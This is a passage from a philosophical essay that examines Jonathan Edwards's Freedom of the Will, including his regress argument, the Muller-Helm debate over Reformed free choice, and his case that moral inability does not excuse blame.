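Edwards ends Part I with liberty, which he says means, in common speech, the "power, opportunity or advantage, that any one has, to do as he pleases". Compulsion can take it away, and so can restraint, which keeps a person from acting on his will. Liberty belongs to the person, not to the will. A bird released from a cage is free to fly, but it would be odd to say that the bird's power of flying is free to fly.

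Edwards holds that a person is perfectly free as long as nothing prevents him from carrying out his choice, "let the person come by his volition or choice how he will". By this standard, if a hypnotist makes a man want to give away his savings, the man gives them away freely. Edwards claims only to report the ordinary meaning of "freedom", but many people would hesitate to call this man free.

In his letter on Kames, Edwards argued that nobody can conceive of a greater liberty than doing as one pleases. Someone might also ask for the liberty of choosing as he pleases. Edwards replied that choosing is itself one of the things people do, and that the request leaves unexplained how the person came to be pleased with that choice. If he says that he chose to be pleased with it, we can ask the same question about that earlier choice.

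According to Edwards, Arminians set different conditions for liberty. They required that the will determine itself, that nothing necessitate its choices, and that the mind be evenly balanced before it chooses.

Edwards's own account of who can deserve praise or blame omits all of these conditions. A moral agent needs reason and a sense of good and evil and of what deserves praise or blame. It must also be able to respond to moral motives it understands and to act on its choices. The sun does great good and a fire in a city does great harm, but neither is a moral agent. Animals are not moral agents either, because Edwards thinks they act from instinct and have no sense of desert. God is a moral agent in the highest degree, although no one can command, threaten or reward him, so being subject to a law is not essential to moral agency.

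### Why no one can choose all their choices

An Arminian will say that the list leaves out the most important condition, a will that determines itself. Edwards opens Part II with *Showing the manifest inconsistence of the Arminian notion of Liberty of Will*, in which he argues that nothing could meet this condition. He first points out that a will is not an agent, so "the will determines itself" can only mean that a person determines his choices by willing. His argument then runs as follows:

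1. Suppose that a person's will determines all his free choices.
2. The will determines things by choosing them, as when someone moves a hand by choosing to. So an earlier choice determines each free choice.
3. If the earlier choice is free, a still earlier one determines it, and so on back to the first choice in the series.
4. No earlier choice determined the first one, so by the Arminian definition it was not free. But the first choice fixed all the others, so they were not free either.

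If the first choice were free, another choice would have to come before it, which is a contradiction. A longer series has the same problem. Edwards imagines a chain of ten thousand links, each moving the next. If something outside the chain moves the first link, no part of the chain moves itself. An endless series would also fail, since no human being has had time to make endless choices.

Edwards also answers the objection that a person can always stop and think before he acts. He argues that deciding to stop and think is itself an act of will, so if the person's freedom lies there, the argument applies to that decision too.

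Edwards also considers a reply that he says he invented himself, that the soul might determine its choice directly, without any earlier act. He objects that to use the power of choosing is already to choose, and that determining something is an action, which must come before its effect.

Reid, in *On the Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788), later defended a view much like this one. He defined a moral agent's liberty as "a power over the determinations of his own will". His defenders can say that the person causes the choice without having to do anything else first, and that making the choice is how the person uses the power. Edwards's objection depends on the disputed assumption that an exertion must always be separate from its effect. His argument is therefore decisive against the view that we choose all our free choices, but much weaker against the view that we simply make them.

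Edwards has another argument against the second group, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as one half of a dilemma, with the regress as the other. If neither an earlier choice nor the person's reasons and character determine a choice, it happens by accident. Edwards thought that such a choice could not make anyone better or worse, just as a tree is no better because more swans land on it and a rock is no more wicked because rattlesnakes often crawl over it. Reid's defenders will answer that a choice the person causes is not an accident. They then need to explain why the person made that choice and not another, when everything about him beforehand was compatible with either.

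To extend moral necessity to every act, Edwards also needs the claim that nothing begins to exist without a cause, which he defends two sections later. If every choice has a cause, and that cause cannot always be an earlier choice, then something else must ultimately determine what people choose. Edwards says this is the prevailing motive. In Part III he writes that the will "in every instance, acts by moral necessity", whether a person is giving in to a lifelong craving or choosing between two nearly equal dishes. Someone who thinks a cause can make a choice likely without making it certain could accept the regress argument and still reject this conclusion.

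## Whether Edwards kept or changed the Reformed view of free choice

Turretin thought the will follows the last practical judgement, and Edwards thought it follows the prevailing motive. Richard Muller, an American historian of Reformed theology, argues that Edwards replaced the older Reformed view of free choice with a determinist one. The philosopher Paul Helm argues that Turretin and Edwards were both compatibilists, and that Edwards mainly dropped the scholastic vocabulary. Muller and Helm have debated this in print for more than a decade.

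### Muller's case

According to Heidelblog, Muller first set out his view in a 2010 lecture. He published it the next year as *Jonathan Edwards and the Absence of Free Choice*, which he reprinted with two other essays on Edwards in *Providence, Freedom, and the Will in Early Modern Reformed Theology* (2022).

Muller begins by distinguishing free will from free choice. Free will means the will acts of its own accord, without coercion. Free choice means a person deliberates and selects one thing when he could have selected another. He says the older Reformed writers affirmed both, while Edwards kept uncoerced willing but gave up the ability to choose otherwise.

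The older writers also recognised three kinds of cause. A necessary cause can produce only one effect in its circumstances, as when fire burns dry straw. A contingent cause may or may not produce its effect, and a free cause, such as the human will, is not limited to one effect. The Westminster ministers used this scheme when they wrote that God orders events to happen "either necessarily, freely, or contingently". Muller argues that in Edwards's account motives limit the will to one effect, so a choice is as necessary as the burning of the straw.

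Muller illustrates the point by quoting a 1674 letter in which the Dutch philosopher Spinoza says that a falling stone would think it was moving freely if it became aware of its effort to keep moving but did not know what had set it in motion. The comparison is unfair to Edwards in one respect, because the stone's awareness does nothing to make it fall, whereas Edwards thought that what people see and want produces their choices. But on Edwards's view, a person with the same motives could not have chosen differently, just as the stone could not have fallen upwards.

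Some older texts support Muller. *The Reformed Freedom of Choice vs. Determinism*, a collection compiled by supporters of his view at Reformed Books Online, includes a 1603 disputation by Franciscus Gomarus, Arminius's chief opponent at Leiden. Gomarus wrote that unregenerate people can do nothing but sin, yet they sin freely, because they could have left each act undone. Bremen's delegates to the Synod of Dort, the assembly that condemned the Remonstrants in 1619, said that when people deliberate, "the opposite of what we will remains possible". William Twisse, who presided over the Westminster Assembly, wrote that God determined what Herod and Pilate would do in the crucifixion, but also ordained that their acts should have "a possibility of not coming to pass".

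These passages show that the older theologians spoke of alternatives in human choice, even in choices God had decreed. They do not settle whether Pilate could have acted differently if everything before his choice had been exactly the same, or only if something had been different.

### Possible at the same moment

*Reformed Thought on Freedom* (2010), edited by the Dutch scholars Willem van Asselt, Martijn Bac and Roelf te Velde, examines six Reformed theologians, from Girolamo Zanchi in the sixteenth century to Bernardinus de Moor in the eighteenth. Drawing on Antonie Vos's work on the theologian John Duns Scotus (1266–1308), the editors attribute to these six an idea now called synchronic contingency.

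Something is contingent if it could be otherwise. Suppose that Ruth, a town councillor, raises her hand at noon to vote for a new road. On the diachronic account, her vote is contingent because things could be different at another time. A minute earlier she could still have decided to keep her hand down, but at noon it is too late. On the synchronic account, keeping her hand down is still possible at noon, when she raises it. At that moment she has both the power to raise her hand and the power to keep it down, and she uses one of them. She does not have the power to do both at once, which would be a contradiction.

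The editors use this idea to explain how God can decree a choice and leave it free. If God decrees that Ruth will vote for the road, she will certainly do so. The connection between the decree and the vote is necessary, but the vote itself is not, because God could have decreed something else and Ruth keeps her power to refrain. Bac's example is "If God wills that Socrates sits, it is possible that he runs." The editors call this "dependent freedom". They say it is neither libertarian, because the creature depends wholly on God, nor compatibilist, because the alternative remains real.

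In *Divine Will and Human Choice*, Muller (2017) took a position between Vos's group and Helm. He agreed that the older Reformed writers believed in genuine alternatives, but he doubted that Scotus was their main source and noted that the term "synchronic contingency" is modern. He also thought that synchronic contingency could not explain how God decrees free acts. He explained this instead through concurrence, the doctrine that God as first cause and the creature as second cause both cause the same act. He later wrote that most of the Reformed writers he had studied thought God moves the will from being able to choose to actually choosing, making the will's own causality effective.

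Kim adds a reason to doubt the link with Scotus. Scotus allowed the will to depart from the intellect's judgement, while Turretin insisted that the will must follow the intellect's last judgement. Since Turretin also allowed indifference only in the will considered by itself, Kim finds no clear evidence of synchronic contingency in Turretin, the theologian both sides discuss most.

### Helm's replies

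Helm first replied in *Jonathan Edwards and the Parting of the Ways?* (2014). He took Muller to claim that the Reformed before Edwards believed in the liberty of indifference, not merely in freedom from constraint.

Muller (2014), in *Jonathan Edwards and Francis Turretin on Necessity, Contingency, and Freedom of Will*, answered Helm partly with evidence of how people had read Edwards. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, some attacked Edwards for abandoning the Reformed view of free choice, some praised him for it, and others defended him as faithful to the Westminster standards, though somewhat more deterministic than his predecessors. This is good evidence that Muller did not invent the problem, but weaker evidence of what Turretin meant, since the readers disagreed and most were interested mainly in Edwards. Helm replied again in the same issue of the journal.

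After Muller's 2017 book, Helm returned to Turretin in a 2018 article and argued that rational willingness is a compatibilist kind of freedom. Muller had pointed out that the older writers thought people could choose between contraries or choose neither, but Helm answered that Edwards recognised this too. A compatibilist can agree that a man in a shop may buy the red scarf, the blue one or neither, and still hold that his motives determine which he does.

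Helm also observed that Turretin and Edwards agreed that God, Christ in his human nature and the redeemed in heaven do not act from indifference. The Gospel Coalition's *Christological Arguments for Compatibilism in Reformed Theology* develops the case of Christ. On the traditional view, Christ could not sin but his human will was free, so freedom does not require the ability to sin. Christ might still have had several good alternatives, such as teaching in one village or the next. The argument therefore works against the view that freedom requires the ability to do evil, but not against the view that it requires alternatives of some kind.

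Muller replied in *Neither Libertarian nor Compatibilist* (2019) that Helm had misunderstood how the scholastics related the intellect to the will. They believed that the will has several powers at the same moment, although its choices come one after another. Helm responded in *Reforming Free Will* (2020), arguing that synchronic contingency is implausible and that without it the older Reformed writers are compatibilists. He added that Edwards admired Turretin's theology and told a Scottish correspondent that he could subscribe to the Westminster Confession. So Edwards did not think he was leaving the tradition, but he may have changed it without noticing.

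Helm asked what an unused power amounts to once a person has chosen. If Ruth voted at noon, for example, her power to refrain then is now in the past, so how does it help to explain her vote? Schendel (2021), reviewing *Reforming Free Will*, thought Helm had missed the point, since the claim is that Ruth could have refrained at noon because she had the ability then, not that she can undo her vote now.

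Schendel is right about what the claim means, but this kind of ability does not rule out compatibilism. Edwards could agree that Ruth's arm and mind were in working order at noon and that she would have kept her hand down if she had wanted to. To disagree with him, the Dutch scholars need the stronger claim that she could have refrained at noon even with her motives, her judgement and God's decree exactly as they were. This is unconditional ability, and Turretin rejected Molina's definition of freedom in those terms.

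Helm also objected that God could not infallibly know what Ruth will do if she is really able to do the opposite. He thought Edwards explained this knowledge better, since for Edwards God knows all the causes that determine her choice. Schendel answered that Helm was treating God as one more cause alongside Ruth's reasons and desires, when God is the cause of the whole order in which she reasons and chooses. On this view, Ruth's freedom does not compete with God's action, but Schendel's answer does not show that she could have refrained from voting once God had decreed that she would vote.

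Barone's *Jonathan Edwards on Necessity and Contingency* (2020) reconsidered Muller's 2014 claims about Edwards. *Muller's Compatibilism*, a 2024 article, criticises Muller for not engaging with contemporary compatibilists. The criticism has some force, because Muller's 2017 book took compatibilism to mean that freedom is the power to do what one wants without impediment. Many recent compatibilists also require that a person be able to recognise reasons and act on them, which brings them closer to Turretin's "judgment of reason" and to Edwards's own conditions for moral agency.

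### Turretin and Edwards on the freedom of God

Turretin argued in his third question on free choice that God is free although he cannot be evil, so freedom needs only "a spontaneity and willingness depending upon a judgment of the reason" (in the translation Kim quotes). Edwards made the same point in part 4, section 7, where he wrote that it is "no disadvantage or dishonor" for a being "necessarily to act in the most excellent and happy manner" when the necessity comes from the perfection of its own nature.

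Edwards and Turretin both leave alternatives out of their definitions of freedom, and Muller has to explain why Turretin did so. He can argue that Turretin was rejecting only Molina's kind of indifference, or only the idea that a free being must be able to do evil. But Turretin also wrote that the will "can never be without determination", from God's providence outside it and from the intellect's judgement within. This seems to conflict with Muller's statement that all parties to the old debate thought the will is not determined, from outside or inside, to one effect. The best reply is that Muller is describing the will in itself, while Turretin is describing the will in the act of choosing. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that the person no longer has alternatives when choosing.

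Helm also has to explain Turretin's remark, in his sixth topic, on providence, that "the will, when it determines itself, can still be in itself indifferent". According to Kim, Helm treats such remarks as a by-product of the old psychology, in which writers described the intellect and the will separately and so could call the will indifferent even though the intellect determines what it does. Kim thinks Helm underrates a distinction that Turretin used to show that God's decree does not make events necessary in themselves. Edwards did not use the distinction. He held that something earlier makes every choice certain, and that in this sense no choice is contingent.

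The passages on God's freedom also differ in scope. Turretin's argument concerns good and evil, and leaves open whether God has alternatives among good things, such as making this world or another. Edwards thought that God necessarily does what is wisest in every case. The Scottish theologian John "Rabbi" Duncan complained that Edwards had theorised about will as such and so bound every will, including God's, in a chain of necessity. In *Reforming Free Will*, Helm replies that nothing can determine God, because he has no cause outside himself. That answers part of the complaint, but if God's own goodness and wisdom settle everything he does, he still could not have made a different world unless it was equally wise to do so.

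Helm seems to be right that in Turretin's account a person who has reached a final judgement, under God's decree, cannot then choose otherwise. But Turretin did not say that earlier events in the created world always settle what that judgement will be. While Ruth is weighing the cost of the road against the traffic it will relieve, Turretin could hold that God's decree makes her verdict certain but nothing in her character or circumstances does. Edwards could not, because he held that her prevailing motive settles her choice and that this motive also has a cause. If everything else that happened before noon were the same, Edwards's Ruth would have to vote the same way, while Turretin's might vote differently unless God had decreed the same vote.

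### One tradition or one branch

Nearly all the Reformed theologians in this debate were compatibilists if compatibilism means only that people can be free and responsible when God has settled what they will do. Muller himself says that they thought free choice and God's will compatible. If compatibilism means that a person's prior motives fix every choice, the term fits Edwards and his followers, who are one branch of the tradition, but probably not Gomarus, Twisse or Turretin.

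A Reformed theologian persuaded by Reid's criticisms of Edwards can therefore reject the rule that the strongest motive always prevails and still accept the Westminster Confession. An Arminian who refutes that rule has not refuted Turretin. The Reformed confessions still exclude some theories of free will, however. The theologian Oliver Crisp has suggested that a "libertarian Calvinist" could say that God merely foresees and permits some human acts, but Muller reports that Crisp recognised this view would fall outside the confessions.

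Muller's reading only partly explains how fallen people can be blamed for sin. If the older writers were right that the opposite of each choice remains possible, a clerk who steals from the till could have left the money there, which makes it easier to blame him for the theft. But on Gomarus's view, the clerk could not have avoided sinning altogether. Without grace, he might have left the money out of fear of prison or pride in his reputation, but not out of the love he owed God, so he would still have sinned. Such a person has the alternatives that Muller finds in the older theologians, but he can choose only among sins. To blame him for sinning at all, those theologians too had to rely on the claim that he sins willingly, and on Augustine's claim that humanity brought its inability to avoid sin on itself.

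## Why moral inability does not excuse, according to Edwards

In Part II of *Freedom of the Will*, Edwards argues that nobody could have a self-determining will. In Part III he asks whether praise and blame would require one. He begins with God, the human soul of Christ, and sinners whom God has abandoned to their sins. He argues that Christians already praise or blame all of these, although none of them could have willed otherwise. He then argues from the nature of commands, and in Part IV from the way ordinary people judge one another.

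### Praising God

In *God’s moral Excellency necessary, yet virtuous and praiseworthy*, Edwards quotes Whitby's claim that if all human actions are necessary, "virtue and vice must be empty names". Whitby also allowed that God does not have the freedom he demanded for human beings. Edwards uses this admission against him:

1. God is necessarily good.
2. God deserves praise for his goodness, and more of it than anyone else.
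3. So necessary goodness can deserve praise.

Calvin had already imagined someone sneering that God earns little praise for a goodness he is bound to keep. He answered, in a passage The Gospel Coalition quotes, that God's inability to do evil comes from "His boundless goodness", not from "violent impulsion". Edwards went further, saying at the end of a section in Part IV that God's holy actions are praiseworthy "because they are most perfectly necessary". In his view, the necessity shows how completely God loves what is good.

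Whitby could reply that there are two kinds of praise, since people admire a ruby for its colour but admire a firefighter in a different way. Edwards anticipates this reply and says that if God's goodness is like the brightness of the sun, then virtuous people deserve a kind of regard to which God "can have no pretension". He challenges his opponents to say what this regard is. It cannot be esteem, love, admiration, honour or gratitude, because the biblical writers give all of these to God above anyone else.

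Edwards's challenge has a plausible answer. People give one another credit for doing right when they might have done wrong. A gambler who walks past the betting shop earns this credit, but God cannot. Saying so need not insult God, any more than saying that he cannot be brave because nothing can endanger him. Edwards has therefore not shown that all praise is of one kind. His point about gratitude is harder to answer. He asks why anyone should thank God for his goodness if necessity undermines gratitude as much as force does. People feel little gratitude to a man who helped only because someone held a gun to his head. If believers are right to thank God for a kindness that his nature made certain, then necessity does not undermine gratitude as force does.

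His opponents could still deny the first premise. Albert Bledsoe, a nineteenth-century American critic of Edwards, did something like this in *scheme of necessity*, where he called a necessary holiness a contradiction. Anyone who agrees with him and still calls God holy must say that God's holiness is not necessary. Edwards thought the Arminians of his own day could not say so without undermining one of their own arguments. They argued that certain Calvinist doctrines must be false because a good God could not act as those doctrines describe, and this argument fails if God could stop being good.

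The argument from God's necessary goodness also covers only praise. Blame brings resentment and punishment, so we may need stronger grounds to blame someone fairly than to praise them. A teacher might readily praise a naturally kind child but hesitate to punish a naturally cruel one. Edwards therefore also needs an example of someone who is necessarily evil and still blameworthy.

### Christ on trial

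Before he turns to evil, Edwards addresses the objection that God is too unlike human beings to serve as an example. In private notes written years earlier, extracted on A Puritan's Mind, he had already replied that if anyone will not allow the case of God, there is still Christ, "who was a man as well as we". Whitby set God aside because he agreed with the English theologian Herbert Thorndike that freedom requires indifference only for "man alone in this state of travail and proficience", meaning people still on trial and making progress in this life. *Jonathan Edwards's Freedom of the Will and his defence of the impeccability* (2007) quotes the remark, which Edwards knew. Thorndike's restriction exempts God and the saints in heaven, but it does not obviously exempt Christ, who lived a human life on earth.

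In *The Acts of the Will of the human soul of Jesus Christ*, Edwards argues:

1. It was impossible for Christ's human soul to will anything sinful.
2. Christ was on trial. God gave him commands and promised him rewards, and he deserved praise for obeying.
3. So a human being on trial can be subject to commands, and can deserve praise and reward, even if he cannot will what is wrong.

Edwards spends longest on the first premise because some leading Arminians, including the Dutch theologian Simon Episcopius, denied it. He gives eleven reasons, most of them based on God's promises. God had promised through Isaiah to keep his servant from failing, and had forgiven people who lived before Christ because of what Christ was going to do. Edwards says that if Christ might have sinned, God had relied on a staff that could break.

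For the second premise, Edwards uses Whitby's own signs that a person is on trial: his sufferings are called trials, God makes promises to him, and Satan tempts him. The New Testament writers describe Christ in all three ways. If necessity excluded merit, Edwards says, Christ's prayer for the men nailing him to the cross would deserve no more reward than the working of "a clock or mere machine".

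Calvin and Turretin had also appealed to Christ, Calvin mainly to his sayings. Christ said that no one could come to him unless the Father drew them, and he told his disciples, "Apart from me you can do nothing". Yet he also urged people to come and spoke of God rewarding faithful servants. If Calvin has understood these sayings correctly, Christ thought exhortation was compatible with human inability. An Arminian will say that God draws everyone and so gives everyone the power to come.

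Turretin's argument was closer to Edwards's. He wrote that Christ "obeyed God most freely and yet most necessarily because he could not sin". He answered the suggestion that Christ could have sinned but never did by saying that a redeemer who could have sinned could not have saved anyone. He also held that Christ could bear the punishment of others only if he consented to it. Christ's death was therefore both necessary and willing. Turretin used this example to show that freedom does not consist in indifference. Edwards added the commands, promises and temptations, which make Christ's position more like that of the people Whitby wrote about.

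Most of Edwards's eleven reasons show that Christ was certain not to sin, but do not explain why. A critic could say that God foresaw what Christ would freely choose and made his promises accordingly. Edwards could reply that he defines philosophical necessity as certainty, but the critic could then accept the certainty and deny that anything in Christ's soul produced it. Edwards's first reason is stronger in this respect, because God's Spirit upholding Christ is a cause. The 2007 article finds a fuller answer across Edwards's writings, arguing that he thought Christ could not sin because of the disposition of his own heart, which became holier throughout his life. That would make Christ's obedience a clear case of moral necessity.

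Followers of Thomas Aquinas explain Christ's freedom differently from Edwards. According to *Freedom And Impeccability*, Christ's will was fixed on the good in general, but no particular good necessitated it. His death would save others but was terrible in itself, so it did not attract him irresistibly, and God's command to die did not change that. This account leaves Christ more freedom than Edwards does. But on this account too, Christ obeyed freely "even though He could not disobey", which is the point Edwards needs against Whitby.

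### Judas and others given up to sin

For necessary evil, Edwards turns to biblical passages in which God abandons people to their sins, such as Paul's statement that God "gave them up to vile affections". In *The case of such as are given up of God to sin*, he explains that God gives people up by arranging things, through what he does or does not do, so that they go on sinning. He argues:

1. When God gives people up to sin, it is necessary that they go on sinning.
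2. They are to blame for the sins they then commit.
3. So people can be to blame for sins they could not avoid.

Edwards's main example is Judas. Christ had said that Judas would betray him but still spoke of the betrayal as a worse sin than Pilate's. Here too, a critic can reply that predicting a betrayal is different from causing it.

Whitby denied the first premise and allowed only extreme difficulty. Edwards replies that this does not help, because if impossibility excuses a person completely, difficulty must excuse him in part, and more so the greater it is. If ten degrees of difficulty would make an act impossible, someone facing nine degrees has only one-tenth of the usual blame for not doing it.

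Edwards imagines a pair of scales in which one scale can think and push itself down with a force of ten pounds. If someone puts a ten-pound weight in the opposite scale, the thinking scale cannot move down, and nobody can blame it. If the weight is nine pounds, the thinking scale can still push down with a force of one pound, and that is all anyone can require of it. On Whitby's principles, a man with a strong tendency to cruelty is like the thinking scale against the nine-pound weight. He is more likely to act cruelly, but each cruel act is less blameworthy, so his tendency does not expose him to more guilt than other people face.

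The step from impossibility to difficulty is reasonable. A swimmer who fails to rescue a child from heavy surf is less to blame than one who fails in a calm pool. Whitby could accept that temptation also reduces blame, since many people would judge a hungry thief less harshly than a well-fed one. It would be much harder for him to accept that the lighter blame always exactly offsets the greater likelihood of sinning. That is true only if blame falls in strict proportion to difficulty, as Edwards assumes, and Whitby need not accept such a precise rule.

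Whitby might also argue that people like Judas are to blame for what they do after God abandons them because their earlier free sins led him to abandon them, as in the case of the drunk driver. But Edwards says in Part IV that people resent an injury from a malicious man differently from an injury by someone "perfectly delirious", even if the delirious man caused his own madness. Both men may have an earlier fault, but only the malicious man now wishes his victim harm. An earlier fault therefore cannot account for all of our resentment. However, the comparison does not show that we would still blame the malicious man if he had played no part in becoming malicious.

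### A command to the will

The next argument does not depend on the Bible. In *Command and Obligation to Obedience, consistent with moral Inability to obey*, Edwards asks what part of a person a command addresses. A hand cannot understand an order or agree to it. It moves as the person wills, and so it obeys only in a secondary sense. From this he argues:

1. Only the will can comply with a command or refuse to comply.
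2. So every command requires, first of all, a certain act or state of the will.
3. Moral inability to obey is the will's own refusal or failure to comply.
4. So moral inability to obey is disobedience, and cannot excuse it.

Suppose a mother tells her son to apologise to his sister. If he is willing but has lost his voice, he has done what he can. If he cannot bring himself to be sorry, he lacks what she asked for.

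The argument shows that the son has not done what his mother asked, but someone may still wonder whether he could have been sorry and, if not, why she should blame him. Edwards's answer depends on his account of excuses. When the will is supposed to produce an action, an excuse shows that the person willed the right thing and something else prevented it, so that "the person has done his duty". Someone who did not will the right thing has no such excuse. This account fits many everyday excuses, but not all. A feverish patient who hits a nurse may intend to hit her, and we excuse him because he does not understand what is happening. Edwards can excuse him too, but only because his understanding has failed, not because his will was unable to do better.

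Edwards also points out that a command can require a will that a person does not yet have, since it would otherwise be useless. It can also require a will that the person still lacks after hearing the command, or nobody could ever disobey. Both points are true, but they do not settle the dispute, because Whitby also thought that God commands people to will what they do not yet will. He denied only that God commands them to will what they are unable to will.

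In the same section Edwards argues that his opponents' own view makes commands pointless. If something in the soul settles every choice before the person wills anything, he neither willingly obeys nor willingly disobeys when the choice is settled. If choices happen by chance, "laws can be of no use to direct and regulate perfect accident". And if freedom requires an even balance, every effective law reduces freedom, since laws are meant to make people favour one side. A driver who slows down for fear of a fine would be less free than one who did not care. This last point is a serious problem for anyone who defines liberty as balance, but not for Reid, on whose view the fine gives the driver a reason and she still decides for herself how to act on it.

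### The worse the heart, the better the excuse

Edwards's best-known argument against moral inability as an excuse takes up only a few lines:

1. A person's moral inability to do good consists in the strength of his inclination to evil.
2. That inclination "is the very thing wherein his wickedness consists".
3. If moral inability excuses, then the more of it a person has, the better his excuse.
4. So the more wicked a person is, the less he is to blame.

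Edwards argues that if moral inability excused people, a slightly spiteful man would be to blame for his insults, while a man whose spite was overwhelming would be innocent. He finds this absurd, so he rejects the idea that moral inability excuses.

In *It Is Agreeable To Common sense, And The Natural Notions of Mankind*, Edwards supports the claim that moral inability does not excuse by describing how people ordinarily think about blame. They think someone is at fault for "having his heart wrong; and doing wrong from his heart". Children understand this as soon as they can think and speak, long before they wonder what determines the will. People angry with a cruel man may say that "it is as natural to him to act so, as it is to breathe" as a further accusation. They also think better of a man whose love of virtue is so strong that he could hardly act badly.

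Ordinary judgements are more mixed than this. Many people would give more credit to a woman who is terrified of heights and climbs a ladder to save a child than to a roofer who does the same without fear. Edwards could explain much of this difference by saying that her climb shows how strongly she cared about the child, since she had so much fear to overcome. But he would also have to say that if the roofer cared just as strongly, she deserves no more credit than he does, and not everyone will agree.

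Other cases raise doubts about the third and fourth steps. Someone with a compulsion to steal may feel a much stronger urge than a greedy thief, but most people blame the greedy thief more. So the strength of an urge to do wrong does not by itself determine how much blame someone deserves. Edwards might reply that the compulsive thief has no contempt for the people she steals from, or that her illness has damaged her judgement. Either reply may be right, but each adds a condition. The inclination must now express a bad attitude, or belong to someone of sound mind, before its strength adds to the blame.

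Edwards's opponent can add a condition too, that a malicious man is to blame only if he had some part in becoming malicious. On that view, the man with overwhelming malice has the worse character but may not be to blame for it. Edwards's argument refutes anyone who thinks that inability excuses no matter what it consists in, but not an opponent who says that a person must have had some control over his own heart. Whitby assumes something like the first view when he asks who can blame a person for what he could not help. Edwards rejects the condition of control because he thinks that the badness of a vice depends on what it is and not on its cause, but that claim needs its own defence.

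### Why "cannot" sounds like an excuse

Edwards holds that moral inability does not excuse, so he has to explain why so many sensible people think it does. In Part I he says that people learn the word "cannot" in childhood, from obstacles that defeat their efforts. In *The Reasons Why Some Think It Contrary To Common Sense* he adds that such obstacles do excuse, so after years of saying "I could not help it" people come to associate "cannot" with innocence. When a philosopher then says that sinners cannot obey, the sinners seem innocent too, although nothing stops them from doing what they want.

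Edwards compares this to judging distance. Someone who sees a mountain ten miles away has learned to judge that it is bigger than his nose, though he seems simply to see that it is. A man born blind who had just gained his sight would not make this judgement.

Edwards adds two other causes of the belief that moral inability excuses. People imagine a sinner struggling to be good while some outside power defeats him, although moral necessity never works against a person's present choice. It also seems monstrous to them that anyone should burn in hell for ever for sins he could not avoid. Edwards replies that if necessity removed guilt, even the smallest punishment would be unjust, so the horror of hell adds nothing to the argument. He is right about that argument, although someone may still object that everlasting punishment is out of proportion to any sin, avoidable or not.

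Explaining how people came to hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Children may excuse someone stopped by a locked door because they already understand that it is unfair to blame people for what is not up to them. Physical obstacles would then be only the first examples they meet, and moral inability might be another. Edwards needs to show that people judge natural and moral inability differently even when they have a clear example of each.

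In Part IV of *Freedom of the Will*, Edwards argues that moral inability does not excuse by comparing two prisoners. The first is in prison for offending his king, who visits him and offers to free him and make him rich if he will come out and humbly ask for pardon. The man is truly sorry and wants to accept, but he cannot get past the gates of brass and bars of iron. The second man is in prison for rebellion. He is proud and ungrateful, and he hates the king. The king has his chains removed, opens the doors and makes him a similar offer, but the man's pride and malice hold him "by binding his heart", and he refuses. Edwards grants that evil dispositions can be "as strong and immoveable as the bars of a castle", but asks whether anyone could say that the two men are equally free of blame.

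Very few people would say so. But the prisoners also differ in that the first is sorry and the second is not. To separate the two differences, we can add a third prisoner, who is as proud as the second but whose door is still locked. He sneers at the king's offer without trying the door. We would blame him for the sneer, but not for remaining in a cell he could not leave. This supports Edwards, because we judge the man's attitude separately from what he is able to do.

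It is less certain that readers imagine the second man's pride as immovable, even though Edwards says it is. Most of us have seen proud people give way, and we may blame this one because we suspect he could too. If his doctors found that a brain tumour had made him proud and hostile, many people would be less sure he was to blame. Edwards also mentions that the man grew up among people who taught him to be a traitor. He includes this in his description of a bad man, but some readers will take it as a reason for pity.

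Edwards says that the second man has the power to leave because he could easily do so if he pleased. Edwards's critics deny that this is the power that matters. Edwards uses the same reasoning to defend God's invitations to sinners. Arminians objected that God could not sincerely invite people whom he knew to be unable to come. Edwards answers that commands and invitations both express what someone wants another person to do, commands with authority and invitations with kindness. If God can sincerely command people who are morally unable to obey, he can sincerely invite them.

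### Wishing for a better heart

Many people are unlike the second prisoner, because they say that they wish they could love God and cannot. It seems harsh to blame someone for failing at what he sincerely wants to do. In *That Sincerity of Desires and Endeavours*, Edwards replies:

1. Duties such as love and repentance consist in how a person's will is inclined.
2. Anyone who directly wants to have such an inclination already has it.
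3. So if a person lacks it but wishes he had it, he must really want something else that he expects it to bring.
4. Wanting that other thing does not fulfil the duty and does not make up for failing in it.

His examples show how easily people can mistake one desire for another. A drunkard who is also a miser wishes he were sober because drink is costing him money. A man who dislikes religion, and most of whose family die young of consumption, wishes he loved Christ because he is afraid of hell, much as a sick man wants a medicine whose taste he hates. A son who hates his kind and wealthy father wishes he did not, because he expects his hatred to ruin him. Edwards says the son's wish could excuse him only if it were the love he owes his father or something equally good. It is neither, since he cares only about money and position.

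Edwards thinks the word "sincere" adds to the confusion. It can mean merely that a desire is real. Pirates may be sincere in this sense when they join their crew, and so may a man who nurses his neighbour's sick wife because he wants to go on sleeping with her. In the other sense, a sincere person wants what is right for its own sake. Effort that comes only from the first kind of sincerity has no positive moral value, however great the effort is. Edwards compares such effort to noughts placed before a number, which do not change its value. He concludes that God has not promised to reward the prayers and efforts of people who do not yet have true virtue.

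Such efforts can still keep a person from doing something worse. Edwards describes a man in the water holding the hand of a neighbour who cannot swim. The man dislikes his neighbour and is tempted to let go, but he holds on because the neighbour owes him money. Edwards says the man deserves no credit for saving him, but has avoided the greater guilt of letting him drown.

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. A mother with postpartum depression may feel nothing for her baby and yet long to love him for his sake, not because she fears what people will say. Edwards could say that this longing is already love. That seems a wise thing to tell her, and it would mean that she has not failed in her duty. But she would answer that something is missing, and Edwards counts affections as acts of the will. If the feeling she lacks is part of love, then she directly wants an inclination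 that she does not fully have, which Edwards thought impossible. If he allowed that her love is real but weak, he would have to admit that some people who cannot love as they should are sincere in the good sense, and want to love better for the right reason.

### What does excuse

According to Edwards, a person who is sincere in the good sense, and as sincere as he should be, is excused for every remaining failure. If he tries to do something and cannot, then in God's sight "his Will shall surely be accepted for his deed".

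According to Edwards, only a lack of understanding, strength or opportunity excuses a person. When the duty is to will or to love, only a lack of understanding excuses, as with a person who had no way of learning about a benefactor. Angels can understand more than human beings can, so God can require a love from them that he cannot require from us. When the duty is to do something, bodily inability or an outside obstacle also excuses, provided that the person was fully willing. A woman who tries to pull a man from a river but is not strong enough has done everything that God commands.

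Edwards holds that natural difficulty also excuses, but only partly. A person is less to blame for not doing a good act if it would have been just as hard whatever he wanted. A carer who misses a visit because he would have had to walk ten miles through snow has part of an excuse, but one who misses it because he dislikes the patient has none, even if he dislikes the patient so much that he could not have made himself go.

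## Whether being able to act if one chose to is enough

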